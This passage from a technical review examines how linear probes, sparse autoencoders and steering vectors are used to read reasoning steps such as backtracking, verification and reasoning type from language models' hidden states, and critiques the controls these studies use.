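Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at backtracking in the 8-billion-parameter model. They computed a direction from hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. This direction steered the model better than one computed from the backtracking passage itself.

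They also ran the same text through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek used to make the reasoning model. A direction from the base model's states induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Training for reasoning seems to have given an existing direction a new effect.

Ward and colleagues tested whether this direction simply promoted certain words by multiplying it by the model's final scoring matrix. It did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise them, but steered less well. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the direction works by directly promoting such words, although the main measure of backtracking was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Random noise also made "wait" more common, but the backtracking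 direction had a much larger effect.

The same direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was active through much of the model's ordinary text and sometimes inactive when the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions work together to trigger backtracking. A direction can therefore cause a kind of step without showing when the model takes that step on its own.

### Labels from the task and the position

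Ding and colleagues tried to follow a wider range of operations through a whole response. Their framework, CauTrace, tracks the seven operations, or "functional states", from their example about whether a person born in 2000 could vote in 2017.

| State | What it covers | On the voting question |
|---|---|---|
| Premise binding | Connecting the people, conditions and limits in the question | Linking 2000, 2017 and the United States |
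| Knowledge retrieval | Recalling relevant facts | Voters must be at least 18 |
| Reasoning composition | Combining pieces of evidence | Applying the age rule to this person |
| Operational computation | Carrying out numerical or symbolic operations | Working out that the person is 17 |
| Formal rule tracking | Keeping to the task's rules and answer format | Allowing only "yes" or "no" |
| Answer commitment | Selecting an answer and holding to it | Settling on "no" |
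| Self-verification | Checking or revising that answer | Checking "no" against the age and the rule |

A separate linear probe scores each state at each token, using hidden states pooled over a window of up to 32 tokens. Ding and colleagues call the first five states "support" and summarise the order of events with a centre of mass. For scores u_1 to u_T, this is

centre(u) = Σ t × u_t / Σ u_t

If the support scores at four successive tokens are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the centre of support is 1.5. If the commitment scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the centre of commitment is 3.5, two tokens later. A second measure, the verification ratio, is the average verification score divided by the average commitment score.

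The researchers compared correct responses with wholly wrong ones from four Qwen2.5 models, on nine datasets covering facts, mathematics, logic and common sense. The verification ratio was 4.17 in correct responses and 1.07 in wrong ones. It was lower in wrong responses for all four models, and for three Llama models and another Qwen model. Commitment came about 14 tokens after support in correct responses but half a token after it in wrong ones. Overall, verification came later relative to commitment in wrong responses, but the difference was not statistically significant for two of the four Qwen2.5 models.

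Ding and colleagues also recorded which state had the highest score at each token. Knowledge retrieval was followed directly by answer commitment more often in wrong responses than in correct ones, and by rule tracking less often. On the face of it, the models gave wrong answers because they committed too early and did too little checking.

That interpretation depends on how the tokens were labelled. The training labels came from rules based on the type of task, the outcome of the response and the region of the text, rather than from people marking tokens as retrieval or verification. The probes reproduced these labels with AUROCs of 0.990 to 0.999, depending on the model. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure agreement with the rules and don't establish that a probe has found a distinct internal state. If a rule labels the middle of arithmetic answers as computation,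 for example, a probe can reproduce that label by recognising arithmetic and a rough position in the answer.

The effect of window size suggests the same thing. AUROC kept rising up to the longest window tested, 64 tokens, for the two smaller models, but was nearly flat from 16 tokens onwards for the two larger ones. The responses averaged 41 to 77 tokens, so even a 32-token window covers a large part of a typical response. If the labels marked brief operations, pooling over so many tokens should blur them. The probes may mostly be detecting the type of response and how far along it is.

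The labels also depended partly on whether the response was correct. If the rules assigned verification more often to correct responses, the probes would learn to find more verification in those responses, whatever the model was doing. Another problem is that the correct and wrong responses weren't matched by question. Across all the Qwen2.5 tests, the models got 72% of commonsense questions right but only 28% of formal mathematics problems. Comparing correct with wrong responses therefore partly compares common sense with mathematics, and the type of task also helped to determine the labels. It would be much more informative to compare responses to the same question, as Kirin did, and to use labels that don't depend on the outcome.

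CauTrace's other measures gave less consistent results. One measured whether a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks moved the support scores in the same direction. Agreement was lower in wrong responses for three Qwen2.5 models but higher for the smallest. In the paper's main results, a combined score for commitment, switching and verification was higher in wrong responses at every model size. But the paper's robustness check gives a difference of −0.022, which would make the score slightly lower in wrong responses.

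Ding and colleagues also sorted the wrong responses into five types. A simple classifier built from the types' definitions identified early commitment 99% of the time, verification that fails to change the answer 84%, rule failure 25%, and fragmented support 9%. The researchers describe the types as overlapping regions and don't present the seven states as the only possible division of reasoning.

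### Labels from the prompt

Another way to get labels is to tell the model how to approach a task. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six "functional metacognitive states", which are closer to settings for a whole response than to individual steps. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with each pair framing one question in opposite ways. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the two framings using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

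The table gives the accuracy of the best layer's probe for three Qwen3 models, where guessing would give 0.50.

| State | Contrast in the prompt | 0.6B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored / a friend is asking | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Self-assessed capability | Expert / small model that often errs | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Perceived risk | Safety-critical / no stakes | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
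| Computational effort | Answer at once / show all reasoning | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Audience expertise | Researcher / five-year-old | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Intentionality | Facts only / explore freely | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 1.00 on every state, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout averaged 0.74. These two models' layer-by-layer accuracies are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests their test sets had only seven examples, although the paper gives 400 per state.

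The simplest explanation for the high accuracies is that the probes detected the framing sentences. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was 100% accurate after the first layer, and the one for evaluation awareness was 99% accurate. The network has done little processing by then, but attention can already have carried information about earlier words to the last token. Accuracy for audience expertise rose more gradually, from 64% to 99%, so that probe may have needed more than the presence of certain words.

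Li and colleagues then applied the probes to a new set of factual questions, where the probes averaged 81% on the Qwen models. They argue that this rules out shortcuts tied to the original tasks, but the new prompts used the same framing templates, so a probe that recognised those sentences could also transfer. Framings with new wording would have been a better test.

Even when a probe could detect a prompt's framing, the model didn't always behave as expected. For Qwen3-14B, the probe distinguished "scored" prompts from casual ones with 86% accuracy. Yet the model's responses rated slightly lower on a measure of exam-style writing when the prompt said its answer would be scored.

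Li and colleagues next steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards lower effort shortened the 30-billion-parameter model's responses by 28%, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 81% to 88%. Steering Qwen3-14B towards higher self-assessed capability raised its accuracy from 25% to 44%. These percentages fit a test of 16 questions, the number the paper used in a related steering test. If this test also used 16, the first model got one more question right (14 instead of 13) and the second got three more (7 instead of 4). The paper compared adding the direction, subtracting it and leaving the model alone, but did not include a random direction in the comparison.

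The behavioural scores mostly counted visible features of the response. For example, words such as "clearly" and "obviously" counted towards confidence, and mathematical notation and headings counted towards evaluation awareness. Steering towards evaluation awareness made the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models write less formally, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They attribute this to a mismatch between the direction and the behavioural score, which is possible but leaves the meaning of the direction uncertain.

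In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters wrote much more technically when the prompt specified a researcher instead of a child, so they evidently used the information about the audience. Steering along the probe's audience direction had almost no effect. Li and colleagues infer from this that the models encode the audience without acting on it, but the models may have used the information through something other than that direction.

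### Grouping whole solutions without labels

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, avoided choosing the categories in advance. They gave eight models the same 3,800 mathematics problems from five sources and had an algorithm group each model's solutions. Their "generation-replay" procedure works as follows:

1. Let the model write a solution.
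2. Run the problem and the finished solution through the model again, and measure how improbable the model finds its own reasoning. This loss, L, is the average of −log p over the reasoning tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token.
3. For each recorded part m of the network, compute the average absolute size of its activations (its output numbers), a_m, and their root mean square.
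4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to that part's weights. The gradient measures how much L would change if the weights changed slightly.
5. Combine activations and gradient into an importance score: importance_m = a_m × ‖gradient_m‖ / ‖weights_m‖.
6. Join the three numbers for every part into one long vector, the solution's signature.

If a part has an average activation size of 0.5, a gradient of length 0.02 and weights of length 10, its importance is 0.5 × 0.02 / 10 = 0.001. The procedure averages over all the reasoning tokens, so the signature describes a whole solution and can't show where one kind of step ends and another begins.

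The researchers compressed the signatures to 20 dimensions and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each model's solutions from each source into 5 to 12 groups. This produced 225 groups across 40 combinations of model and source. In one group from grade-school word problems, the solutions worked out several quantities in turn and then combined them. In another, the solutions came from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, but they all turned the problem's conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what remained.

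To test whether the groups were real, Goudarzi and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is higher when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The average was a modest 0.20, but in all 40 cases the score beat 200 random divisions with the same group sizes. This is weak evidence that the groups are real, because k-means places nearby points together and would beat random divisions even on evenly spread points with no natural groups.

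The second test checked whether the solutions in each group shared an approach. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each read the five solutions nearest the centre of every group. They counted a group as coherent if at least four of the five shared a specific approach that the topic label didn't already describe. They judged 82% and 77% of the groups coherent, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets made by drawing solutions from other groups. The comparison somewhat favours the real groups, because solutions near the centre of the same group are likely to resemble one another. Some of the shared approaches may also not be very specific, since eliminating variables from a set of equations, for example, is very common in competition mathematics.

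For their most useful control, Goudarzi and colleagues applied the same clustering to word frequencies in the solutions. In 82% of the resulting groups, more than 70% of the problems came from a single topic. Only 37% of the signature groups were that uniform, and about half of those came from a source with just one topic label. The signatures captured something other than topic vocabulary. But the two judges did not assess the text-based groups, whose solutions might also have shared approaches. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the signatures reflect simpler properties of a solution, such as its length or number of equations.

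In the final test, the researchers asked the models to solve the same problem by different methods. The solutions fell into different groups for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. When the researchers only reworded the problem, 70% to 84% of solutions stayed in the original group for seven of the eight models. For the eighth, Mistral-7B, only 48% did.

The contrast looks larger than it is because the two measures use different units. The first counts a problem if any two methods land in different groups, while the second counts each rewording separately. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 30 of the 100 rewordings changed group. Each of the 50 problems had two rewordings, so between 30% and 60% of problems had at least one that changed group, compared with 84% that had methods in different groups. Method still mattered more than wording for this model. But a different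 method also produces different text, and the researchers did not repeat the text-based grouping for this test.

### Separating the mode of reasoning from the content

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to hold the appearance of the text constant. It reports three rounds of experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, each with stricter controls than the last. In the final round, the model explained everyday topics in five modes: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical. Every prompt required ordinary paragraphs so that headings and lists would not reveal the mode.

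A classifier used the model's output probabilities, its attention patterns, a compressed version of the residual stream and changes in the key-value cache, which stores what attention reads from earlier tokens. On topics outside its training data, it identified the mode about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies came within two percentage points of that accuracy.

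The overall tie hid differences between modes. The internal features identified 65% of Socratic responses, compared with 45% for word frequencies and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text. Word frequencies identified 95% of contrastive responses and the internal features 60%, probably because those responses contain distinctive phrases such as "in contrast". The Socratic result justifies repeating the experiment, but there were too few responses per mode to treat it as a finding yet.

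The author also tested whether the classifier was detecting the system prompt. The system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning, but the user's message told the model to write linearly, and the model did. The classifier could not distinguish these responses from ordinary linear ones. This is evidence against it detecting the system prompt, but the responses also read like linear text, so the classifier could still have been responding to their style.

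A later comparison is less convincing. The author trained a small neural network to bring responses in the same mode closer together, after which accuracy was 78% with the internal features and only 14% with word frequencies. But a simpler classifier had reached about 68% with the same kind of word-frequency data, so the text did contain information about the mode. The word-frequency network did far better on its training data than on new topics, which indicates overfitting.

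Attention patterns and the cache were the most useful features, while including the compressed residual stream made the results worse. A reader of the post objected that the experiment might just be training a classifier to tell prompts apart. The author replied by pointing to the tests on new topics and the tests with conflicting instructions. The experiment covers one small model, and the author planned to repeat it on a larger one.

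### Who decides what the functions are?

The lists of functions only partly overlap. Venhoff and colleagues include backtracking but have no separate category for checking an answer, while Ding and colleagues count revision as part of self-verification. A sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" could be uncertainty, backtracking or verification, depending on the list. Ding and colleagues drew on psychological accounts of human problem solving, and a model's reasoning may not divide up in the same way. A probe can accurately identify any of these categories without showing that they are separate operations in the model.

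Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find candidate categories in the hidden states themselves. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses such a network to rebuild each hidden state h from a small number of learned directions. Training minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ × (number of active directions)

where ĥ is the rebuilt state and λ sets the penalty for using more directions. Researchers don't have to specify the behaviours beforehand, but they still choose the size of the network and have to interpret the directions it finds.

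Researchers can test a set of categories by checking whether it helps reproduce the behaviour it describes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used small sparse autoencoders to find categories of sentence in reasoning chains. For each category, they looked for a vector that would induce the behaviour in a base model, and they trained a classifier to decide when to add it. The method recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained on another model's written chains.

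The first figure suggests that the categories capture something useful about reasoning, although another set of categories might do equally well. The second suggests that the results of the earlier steering experiments may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning, because those experiments used models trained on another model's chains.

### Could the probe be reading the words?

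Recalling, checking and backtracking each have typical phrases, and a probe may detect the phrases instead of the operation. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of shortcut on a related problem in *Structured but Silent*. They used probes on the hidden state at the end of a user's request to predict whether the task needed outside information, whether it needed further processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking.

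For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right on 92.5% to 94.8% of the main test requests, compared with 86.0% for the best of three text-based classifiers. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which might suggest a need for live data, but the request already contained the number it asked for. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, and the best text-based classifier's fell to 39%. The probes evidently used more information than the text-based classifiers did, but misleading words still affected them considerably.

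The results for the individual properties also reflect how the researchers defined them. They used a request's literal verb to decide whether it would change something, so "find a hotel" counted as only looking, even if the user meant to book. The Llama probe was 97% accurate on misleading requests aimed at this property, but only 73% and 67% accurate on those aimed at the other two, which had no such rule. We would expect the high score on the first property if the probe was reading verbs.

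For reasoning steps, a stricter test would keep the words the same and vary their function. Researchers could collect many lines that can be either a calculation or a check, like "2017 − 2000 = 17" in the voting example, and make the model answer immediately before each one. If its answer was already stable, the line is more likely to be a check. If the answer changed after the line, the line is more likely to be part of the calculation. These labels would come from the model's behaviour instead of its wording. Researchers would still need to match the two groups for position in the chain, since checks usually come later.

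## How do these readings differ from static probing?

Even before reasoning models existed, researchers worried that a probe might detect words instead of what the model is doing. The worry comes from static probing, in which researchers use hidden states to predict a property of a fixed text, usually one that people wrote. Researchers who probe models during generation have kept the method and most of its controls. But a chain of thought differs from a fixed text in several ways, so some of the controls need adjusting.

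### Probing a fixed text

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammar and meaning from word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed the hidden states of image networks, and others probed those of neural translation systems. Some older translation programs had handled grammar explicitly, but the neural ones had only vectors, so researchers wanted to know how much grammar those vectors contained.

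In a typical static probing experiment, the researcher starts with sentences in which linguists have labeled each word's part of speech. The researcher runs the model on each sentence, saves one hidden state per word, and trains a probe to predict the label from that state. "Dog" in "The dog barks" is a noun regardless of which model processes the sentence or what text comes next. For properties of a whole sentence, researchers usually reduce it to a single vector, such as the last state or the average of the states. Zhang and colleagues describe essentially the same procedure in their 2026 survey.

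High probe scores are hard to interpret. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken them as evidence that the hidden states were good, that the information was easy to extract, or that the model did its own task in a certain way, often without defining these terms. A probe can even do well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error rate from 8% to 2%. For this reason, some researchers compare a trained model with an untrained copy.

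### What changes when the model writes the text

Static probing predicts properties of existing text, such as a word's part of speech, while many of the labels used during generation describe something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether the final answer will be right. If half the continuations from some point succeed, even a perfect probe can't predict the outcome of a single continuation correctly more than half the time. A mediocre score may therefore reflect the randomness of sampling rather than a lack of information in the hidden states.

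Labels can also come from an experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write chains of thought on 25 tasks. They copied hidden states from each chain, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, which nobody could have determined by reading the text.

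Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of state with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. When the researchers applied a probe to a task it wasn't trained on, it beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but the scores were modest, averaging 0.71 and 0.67 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 and 0.62 for tasks of different types. Some recovering states may come from just before the chain wrote the answer, since copying such a state could simply make the model write it. The probe would then partly be detecting an upcoming word, as in Han and colleagues' experiment.

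During generation, each token the model writes becomes part of its input. Wang, Isola and Cheung tested how this affects the hidden states in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026). They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene in writing. Then they measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that a vision model represented as similar. Hidden states averaged over the generated text scored 0.410, while those averaged over the prompt scored 0.184, even though the prompt already contained the caption. A score of 1 would mean the two patterns of similarity match exactly.

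Averaging over the generated tokens also worked better than using any single token, while averaging over the prompt did not. Static probing usually reads one position, so it may miss information spread over a response. However, the experiment measured the general meaning of captions, and a label such as "is about to backtrack" may well be easier to read at one position.

Comparing models is also harder. In static probing, researchers can run the same sentences through different models, but during generation each model writes its own text. If a probe works better on one model, that may be because its text contains more information about what the probe predicts. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same reasoning chains through a reasoning model and its base model.

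Hidden states from the same chain are also strongly correlated, because they share much of their context and often have the same label. A hundred chains of 200 tokens each yield 20,000 hidden states but no more than 100 independent cases. A researcher who treats every state as independent will greatly overestimate how certain the result is.

A chain of thought reveals more as it grows, perhaps hints at first, then intermediate results and eventually the answer. A surface baseline therefore has to use exactly the text available at each point where the probe makes a prediction.

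### Is the probe doing the work itself?

A powerful probe may learn to do a task from any states that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and sentences labelled from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

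They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. The table gives results for three probes on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
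| One middle layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three did almost equally well on the real tags, but the largest was much better at memorising. The control also affected the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

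*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticises it, reporting that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's power.

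The method remains a standard recommendation, for example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it doesn't apply directly to chains of thought. Belinkov points out that it suits labels for single words and that it's unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. A researcher could give every question a random label, but if the test questions are all new, no probe, however powerful, can predict their labels, and the control score will be close to chance. If Boppana and colleagues tested their random-label probe on new questions, its 28% accuracy is little evidence of whether the attention probe could have learned the task itself.

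Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy instead. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log2(p) bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct.

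Bob also needs the probe. In one version of the method, Alice sends it to him and its size counts towards the total. The "online" version works without sending it:

1. Alice sends the labels for a small first block without using a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent and repeat until none remain.

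Suppose there are eight yes-or-no labels. The first two take one bit each. A probe trained on those two examples still predicts at chance, so the next two labels also take one bit each. If training on all four examples lets the probe give each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the last four take about 0.6 bits together. The total is about 4.6 bits, compared with eight without a probe. Labels with a simple relation to the hidden states need fewer bits because the probe learns them from fewer examples.

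On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but encoding the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. The online code gave a similar contrast, 96 kilobits against 515. On the word embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was over 60% longer. The same calculation could work for chains of thought if no question were split between blocks. Otherwise the probe could encode many labels in few bits by recognising a chain it had already seen.

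### Splitting the data and choosing the layer

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, used a meaningless label to show how much the division of the data matters. They sorted 16 exam subjects alphabetically, split them into two groups of eight, and used a probe on the model OLMo 3 7B to predict which group a question belonged to. They measured the predictions with macro-F1. For each group, this score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of the group's questions that were correctly identified, and the two groups' scores are then averaged. Guessing gives about 0.5.

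The probe scored 0.802 when questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test sets. A standard significance test that treated each question as independent gave p = 0.0001, which would mean that chance alone almost never produces such a score. When the researchers kept whole subjects out of training, the score fell to 0.574, which was not significantly better than chance. The probe had learned to recognise subjects and memorised which group each one belonged to.

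The data that researchers should keep out of training therefore depends on the claim they are testing. To test whether a probe works on new questions, they need to put all the states from a question on the same side of the train-test split. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this by dividing each task's questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four. To support a claim about reasoning in general, researchers also need to test the probe on whole tasks that were left out of its training.

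Leakage sometimes has little effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to predict how Gemma-2-9B responds to disturbances in its reasoning, and ignoring the grouping by question changed the results by at most two percentage points. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at one layer was only 24% accurate because it gave test examples the labels of their counterparts in the training set. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56%.

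Researchers also need to choose the layer without looking at the test results. Suppose a model has 40 layers and no information about a yes-or-no label, and a researcher tests one probe per layer on 100 cases. Each probe will be right about 50% of the time, give or take five points. If the layers were independent, the best probe would reach about 61% by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real effect is smaller but still present.

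To avoid this, the researcher can set aside part of the data, compare layers using only the rest, and test the chosen layer once on the part set aside. Repeating this for each part in turn uses all the data. The split used to compare layers must also be free of leakage. In the experiment with paired examples, a researcher who trusted the leaky scores could have rejected a useful layer.

### A perfect probe for types of reasoning

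Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some observations. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B's hidden states distinguish the three. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They labelled each question with the type of reasoning associated with its benchmark.

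At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, and the three groups of states formed separate clusters. But the probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the researchers had turned thinking mode off. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and format. For example, αNLI questions have two options, while the others have four.

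To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted this prediction from the actual state and trained the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation.

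The regression can't support such a strong conclusion, because the benchmark's name and the reasoning label divide the questions the same way. Suppose deductive states average (2, 1) and abductive ones (0, 1). Regression on the benchmark's name predicts roughly these averages, and subtracting them leaves both groups averaging about (0, 0). A linear probe can then barely separate the two groups, whether the original difference came from format or from reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed real signal and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

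The experiment does show that the original 100% is not evidence of separate types of reasoning. Each type came from a different benchmark, so training a probe to predict the reasoning type is the same as training it to predict the benchmark. Any study with this design has the same problem.

Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model from one reasoning type towards another on up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. It answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value corresponds to five random directions doing at least as well as the targeted one:

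p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

The targeted direction was therefore not significantly better than a random one, with six correct answers out of 15 against an average of about five. But with so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

In a third test, the researchers compared the model's written responses with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They infer that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But the descriptions contained technical terms such as "modus ponens", which a model may not use even when it reasons deductively.

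### Knowledge and reasoning in five models

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad looked for a signature that distinguishes recalling knowledge from reasoning. For their main test, they took all the questions from MMLU to avoid differences in format. Eight subjects represented knowledge, including anatomy, world history and law, and eight represented reasoning, including abstract algebra, formal logic and physics. They used 100 questions per subject and tested five models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3.5 in two sizes (9B and 27B) and Gemma 4 31B.

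They always tested the probe on subjects it hadn't seen. To find how often chance would produce an equally good score, they reassigned the two labels to whole subjects in all 12,870 possible ways, with each label going to eight of the 16 subjects. For each assignment, they selected the best place in the network again and retrained the probe, so any advantage from a lucky choice also applied to the comparison scores.

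With the real labels, macro-F1 was between 0.78 and 0.81, and at most 0.42% of the possible label assignments did as well. But a classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the prompt did nearly as well. When both predictors had the same number of features, the text-based one scored 0.755 and the hidden states added only 0.017 to 0.070. None of these gains was significant (p = 0.18 to 0.44).

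The researchers then removed whatever part of the hidden states they could predict linearly from the wording. The scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.70. Four of the five p-values were still below the common threshold of 0.05, but none was below the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance. They could still identify the individual subject well from what remained of the states, so the adjustment had not destroyed all the information.

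Other results count against a common signature. No model had the same best location in all three sets of tasks. During training, accuracy rose in both OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.0, but the separation between knowledge and reasoning subjects shrank in OLMo and grew in Apertus.

However, the test may have missed a real signature. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers added artificial signals to OLMo's hidden states at one location and applied the correction for wording. The test detected none of ten signals when the two groups' averages were two standard deviations apart, and five of ten when they were four apart. In a separate check of the comparison with text, which also required choosing the location, the test detected none even at four standard deviations. At that distance, a probe with exactly the right direction would classify about 98% of cases correctly if the groups were normally distributed.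 The study found no transferable signature, but it can't rule out a moderate one, and perhaps not even a strong one.

Like Sahoo and colleagues, they used the last token of the prompt in their main test. A small pilot on OLMo's written responses had too few tasks to be conclusive. A signature of reasoning could still appear once a model starts working on a problem, but such claims face the same confounds. For example, Ding and colleagues' labels depended partly on the type of task.

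### What else a probe may be reading

The number of controls a study needs depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to predict errors may not mind if a probe relies on wording, but someone who claims to have found a functional signature has to rule out that explanation. The table lists common alternative explanations and ways to test for them.

| What the probe may be reading | Control | What happened in one study |
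|---|---|---|
| Memorised words | Random tags or description length | A large probe reached 92.8% on random tags (Hewitt and Liang) |
| The subject or dataset | Hold out whole tasks and keep the format constant | Macro-F1 fell from 0.802 to 0.574 (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad) |
| Another state or version of the same question | Split the data by question | Accuracy rose from 24% to 56% (*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*) |
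| Chance patterns at the best layer | Choose the layer using only training data | – |
| The visible text | Train a text-only predictor on the same split | Hidden states added at most 0.070 (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad) |
| The next word | Train a second probe to predict it | Next candidate 0.966, final answer 0.221 (Han and colleagues) |
| The difficulty of the question | Compare attempts at the same question | The probe chose the correct attempt in 74% of pairs (Kirin) |
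| The length of the response | Adjust for length or match it | A correlation of −0.73 became +0.41 (Gjølbye and colleagues) |

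## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect something that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. If the second usually rises and falls with the first, a probe that reads only the second will predict the model's answers well, even though changing the second number will never change an answer. To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the model's behavior changes. Forced answering doesn't do this, because it only cuts the text short.

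The table lists the main interventions and what their results can mean.

| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a property | The model needed what the researcher removed, which may include related information | The model may not use the property, or later layers may rebuild it |
| Steering along a direction | The direction can affect the behaviour, though the model may not normally use it that way | The layer, strength or tokens may be wrong, or the model may use another direction |
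| Patching a state into another run | The state contains enough to change the behaviour there | One state may not be enough, or may not fit its new context |
| Swapping a hypothesised variable | The swapped part acts like that variable in the cases tested | The variable may be absent, elsewhere or in another form |

Any large change to a hidden state can disturb a model, so each test needs a random change of equal size for comparison. If steering along a probe's direction flips 40% of a model's yes-or-no answers and random vectors of the same length flip 38%, almost none of the effect is specific to the probe's direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B from one end of a learned direction to the other raised its share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction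 lowered it by 0.3. Sahoo and colleagues' attempt to steer between types of reasoning failed this kind of comparison.

### Removing a property

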